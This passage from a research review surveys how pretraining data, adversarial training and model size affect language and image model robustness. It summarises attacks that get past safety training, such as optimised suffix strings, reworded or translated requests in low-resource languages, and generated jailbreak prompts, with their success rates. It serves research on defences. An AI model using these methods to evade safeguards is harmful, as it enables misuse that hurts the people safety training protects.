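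It is fairer to compare the models at similar losses. The toxic-data model with medium steering has a loss of 2.85, and the clean-data model with strong steering has a loss of 2.88. At these settings, the toxic-data model is much less toxic on one set of prompts and slightly more toxic on the other. Its advantage is clearest under weak steering, where it has toxicity scores of 16.3 and 20.1, compared with 36.3 and 24.8 for the clean-data model, at nearly equal losses.

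The experiment also does not isolate diversity, because adding forum posts made the corpus larger, more toxic and more informal at once. Separating these changes would require a corpus with the same amount of polite forum text. None of the studies described here varied only the diversity of pretraining text and then measured how the model behaved under attack. Li and colleagues come closest, but their result concerns one kind of content that developers usually remove.

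### Which examples to use in adversarial training

Adversarial training fine-tunes a model to refuse prompts that would otherwise lead to harmful answers. A model trained this way can resist a carefully optimised attack and still comply when someone merely rewords or translates the request. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this failure to training prompts that are too few and too similar to represent the ways people write. Their explanation fits a broader hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to understand many kinds of input that its safety training never covers.

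To get more varied prompts, the researchers started with harmful answers and used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write prompts that would plausibly come before them. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the 16 that worked best against the undefended model.

To test whether the choice of prompts mattered, the researchers trained one version of Llama-3-8B on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. At the same level of helpfulness, the version trained on the most effective prompts resisted 78% of attacks with generated prompts, compared with 39% for the other. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, which was still higher than training on the 16 least effective.

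Variety did help among the effective prompts. The attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22% as the number of distinct prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16. All the models trained for the same number of updates. This is a cleaner test of diversity than any of the pretraining studies, but it concerns fine-tuning and varies only the prompts for a fixed list of behaviours.

The next table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B. The last column is a score for helpfulness, and higher is better.

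| Adversarial training | Generated prompts | Any of five attacks | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% | 0.66 |
| Fixed prompts, with worst-case changes to the model's input | 88% | 88% | 0.46 |
| Generated prompts only | 23% | 88% | 0.54 |
| Generated prompts, with worst-case changes | 32% | 36% | 0.46 |

Training on generated prompts protected the model against other generated prompts but left it open to at least one other kind of attack. Training on small worst-case changes to the numbers that represent the prompt had the opposite effect. Only training on both protected the model against most attacks of both kinds, and it made the model much less helpful than the original. The training prompts and the strongest test came from the same method, so the table may overstate how well the defence would hold against a new one.

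In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) independently tested how far such protection extends. They trained text classifiers to resist an attack that adds a short, optimised string to the end of the input. The training also protected against a weaker attack of the same kind. When they moved the string to a point 90% of the way through the input, larger classifiers kept most of their protection, but no size of model was reliably safe when the string came at the beginning. Training on strings of random tokens gave small classifiers some protection against the optimised attack but gave large ones little. High-entropy training examples were therefore much less effective than examples that exposed the classifiers' weakness.

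### Evidence from image models

Image researchers have studied the effect of training data on robustness for longer than language researchers have, and with better controls. Much of this work concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images from the web and the text that accompanies them. Researchers collected a new test set for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure. Most models scored about 12 percentage points lower in accuracy on the new set than on the original, while CLIP scored about 6 points lower.

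Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated why CLIP models are robust. Models that score higher on the original test usually score higher on the new one too, so they measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new test minus the accuracy expected of ordinary ImageNet models with the same original score. If ordinary models that score 75% on the original test score 63% on the new one, a model that scores 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

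CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways, but Fang and colleagues conclude that its more diverse training distribution is the main cause of its robustness. To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with these captions and another on the same pictures with the usual category labels. The two were about equally robust, so learning from text does not explain CLIP's advantage. Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but does not change effective robustness, which rules out the number of pictures as the cause. Only changing the source of the pictures produced large gains in robustness.

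The experiments show that the source of the data matters, but they are weaker evidence about diversity itself, because collections of pictures differ in more than their variety. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested variety more directly by mixing sources. They trained separate CLIP models on 15 million pictures from Flickr, on 15 million from a web crawl, and on 7.5 million from each. The models trained on the mixture had effective robustness between that of the models trained on each source alone. Using all 30 million pictures did not change this.

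Mixing therefore diluted the better source, but which source was better depended on the test. Among the six sources they compared, stock photographs were best for recognising sketches, and pictures from Reddit were best for recognising objects seen from odd angles or against odd backgrounds. A developer who does not know what unusual inputs to expect might still prefer a mixture, since it avoids the worst result. By contrast, the text mixtures of Miranda and colleagues usually beat both of their sources, but that test did not measure how much accuracy a model keeps when the inputs change.

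These two CLIP studies used naturally different pictures and no attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing image models on pictures with altered colours, shapes drawn over them, artistic styles and other changes that leave the object recognisable. The models had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. Ten times as much data went with a success rate for these changes that was 3.2 percentage points lower. But models with more data also tended to be larger. When the researchers fitted both factors together, they obtained

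success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(pictures) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters).

By this formula, training on a thousand times as many pictures lowers the success rate by 1.4 points, while using ten times as many parameters lowers it by 12.5. The most robust model, a version of DINOv2, was trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures and did slightly better than models trained on roughly 155 times as many. The 36 models also differ in design and training method, so the comparison cannot show that careful selection made DINOv2 more robust.

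Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned an older classifier on pictures partly covered by coloured shapes. It then handled new arrangements of shapes but not new colours. The classifiers that failed when a string appeared in a new position showed a similar weakness. In both cases, varied training examples made the model robust only to the kinds of change in those examples, or to similar ones.

Image results may not carry over to text. A picture can change by amounts too small for a person to notice, but text changes a token at a time, and a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Robustness also means something different. An image classifier should give the same label however the picture changes, while a chatbot, as Hu and colleagues point out, should avoid harmful answers whatever the prompt. A language model that understands garbled or translated requests more reliably would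 count as more robust by the standards of image research, but it might also be easier to misuse if its safety training covered only clean English.

### Larger models

Model size had a large effect in the comparison of image models, but the evidence for language models is less consistent. In work first released in 2024, Howe and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models to classify texts and attacked each with optimised strings. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. All Pythia models trained on the Pile, so differences in the pretraining data cannot explain the results.

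On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. In a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Size mattered less overall in Qwen2.5, a family trained on far more text. The researchers concluded that larger models without safety training are not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

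Safety training changed this. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, which had already had it, each larger model resisted the attack better than the one below. Larger classifiers also needed fewer adversarial examples, but more computing power, to reach a given level of robustness. At every size Howe and colleagues tested, the attacker still gained when both sides doubled their computing power. That advantage shrank as models grew, and if the trend continued, defence would eventually need less computing power than attack, but this extrapolates from models much smaller than current commercial ones.

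In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary rewording instead of attacks. They took factual questions and instructions from six datasets and changed their politeness, punctuation, spacing, capitalisation, length or sentence form while keeping the meaning. They then compared each model's answers to the original and changed prompts. All eleven models always chose the most probable token, so differences between the answers should come from the change in the prompt and not from sampling.

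The comparison gives each model a score for changes in wording and another for changes in meaning, where 0 means the answers stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.41 for wording and 0.06 for meaning, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.51 and 0.12. The models often phrased their answers differently but mostly kept the same content. Some of the change is appropriate, since a person who makes a shorter request may want a shorter reply.

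Larger open models were no steadier on most measures than smaller ones from the same family, with some exceptions. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma changed the meaning of its output slightly less than the 2-billion-parameter version. The study used only 16 prompts from each dataset, so it could easily miss rare but serious failures. It also can't show whether training data affects stability, because the models differ in too many other ways. The results do suggest that recent models are still sensitive to wording, as older ones were.

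### Rare words and rare facts

Random splits and strange strings are constructed deliberately, but other inputs are unusual simply because they are rare in the training data. The Pythia models disagreed with each other most about rare tokens. That disagreement is variation between training runs, and it does not show that any one model changes its answer more easily when a question contains a rare word.

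The toy experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how rarity could also make a model sensitive to small changes in its input. If a rare concept's direction mostly overlaps with a common one's, an input that mentions the rare concept will partly activate the common one too, and a small change in wording could decide which concept shapes the answer. The experiment measured only the overlap between directions, not errors, and its sequences contained nothing like a fact about the world.

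Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yong and others in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training text got past a model's safety training. The model must have learned enough of these languages to interpret the requests, but its training to refuse did not extend to them. Adding more text in such a language to pretraining could therefore improve the model's answers in that language without making them safer, unless the safety training also covered it.

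Rewording a question may stop a language model from recalling a rare fact. In experiments by Behnia and colleagues, a small model trained on a fact in only one sentence pattern often failed to recall it in another, and rare facts in real text are likely to appear in few patterns. In a recent study by Omar and colleagues, all three commercial models changed the meaning of their answers least on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall. But the researchers did not sort the questions by how often each fact appears in training text, so their results don't show whether answers are less stable for rare facts. They also compared a model's answers with one another, not with the correct answer, so a model that gave the same wrong date however the question was phrased would count as perfectly stable.
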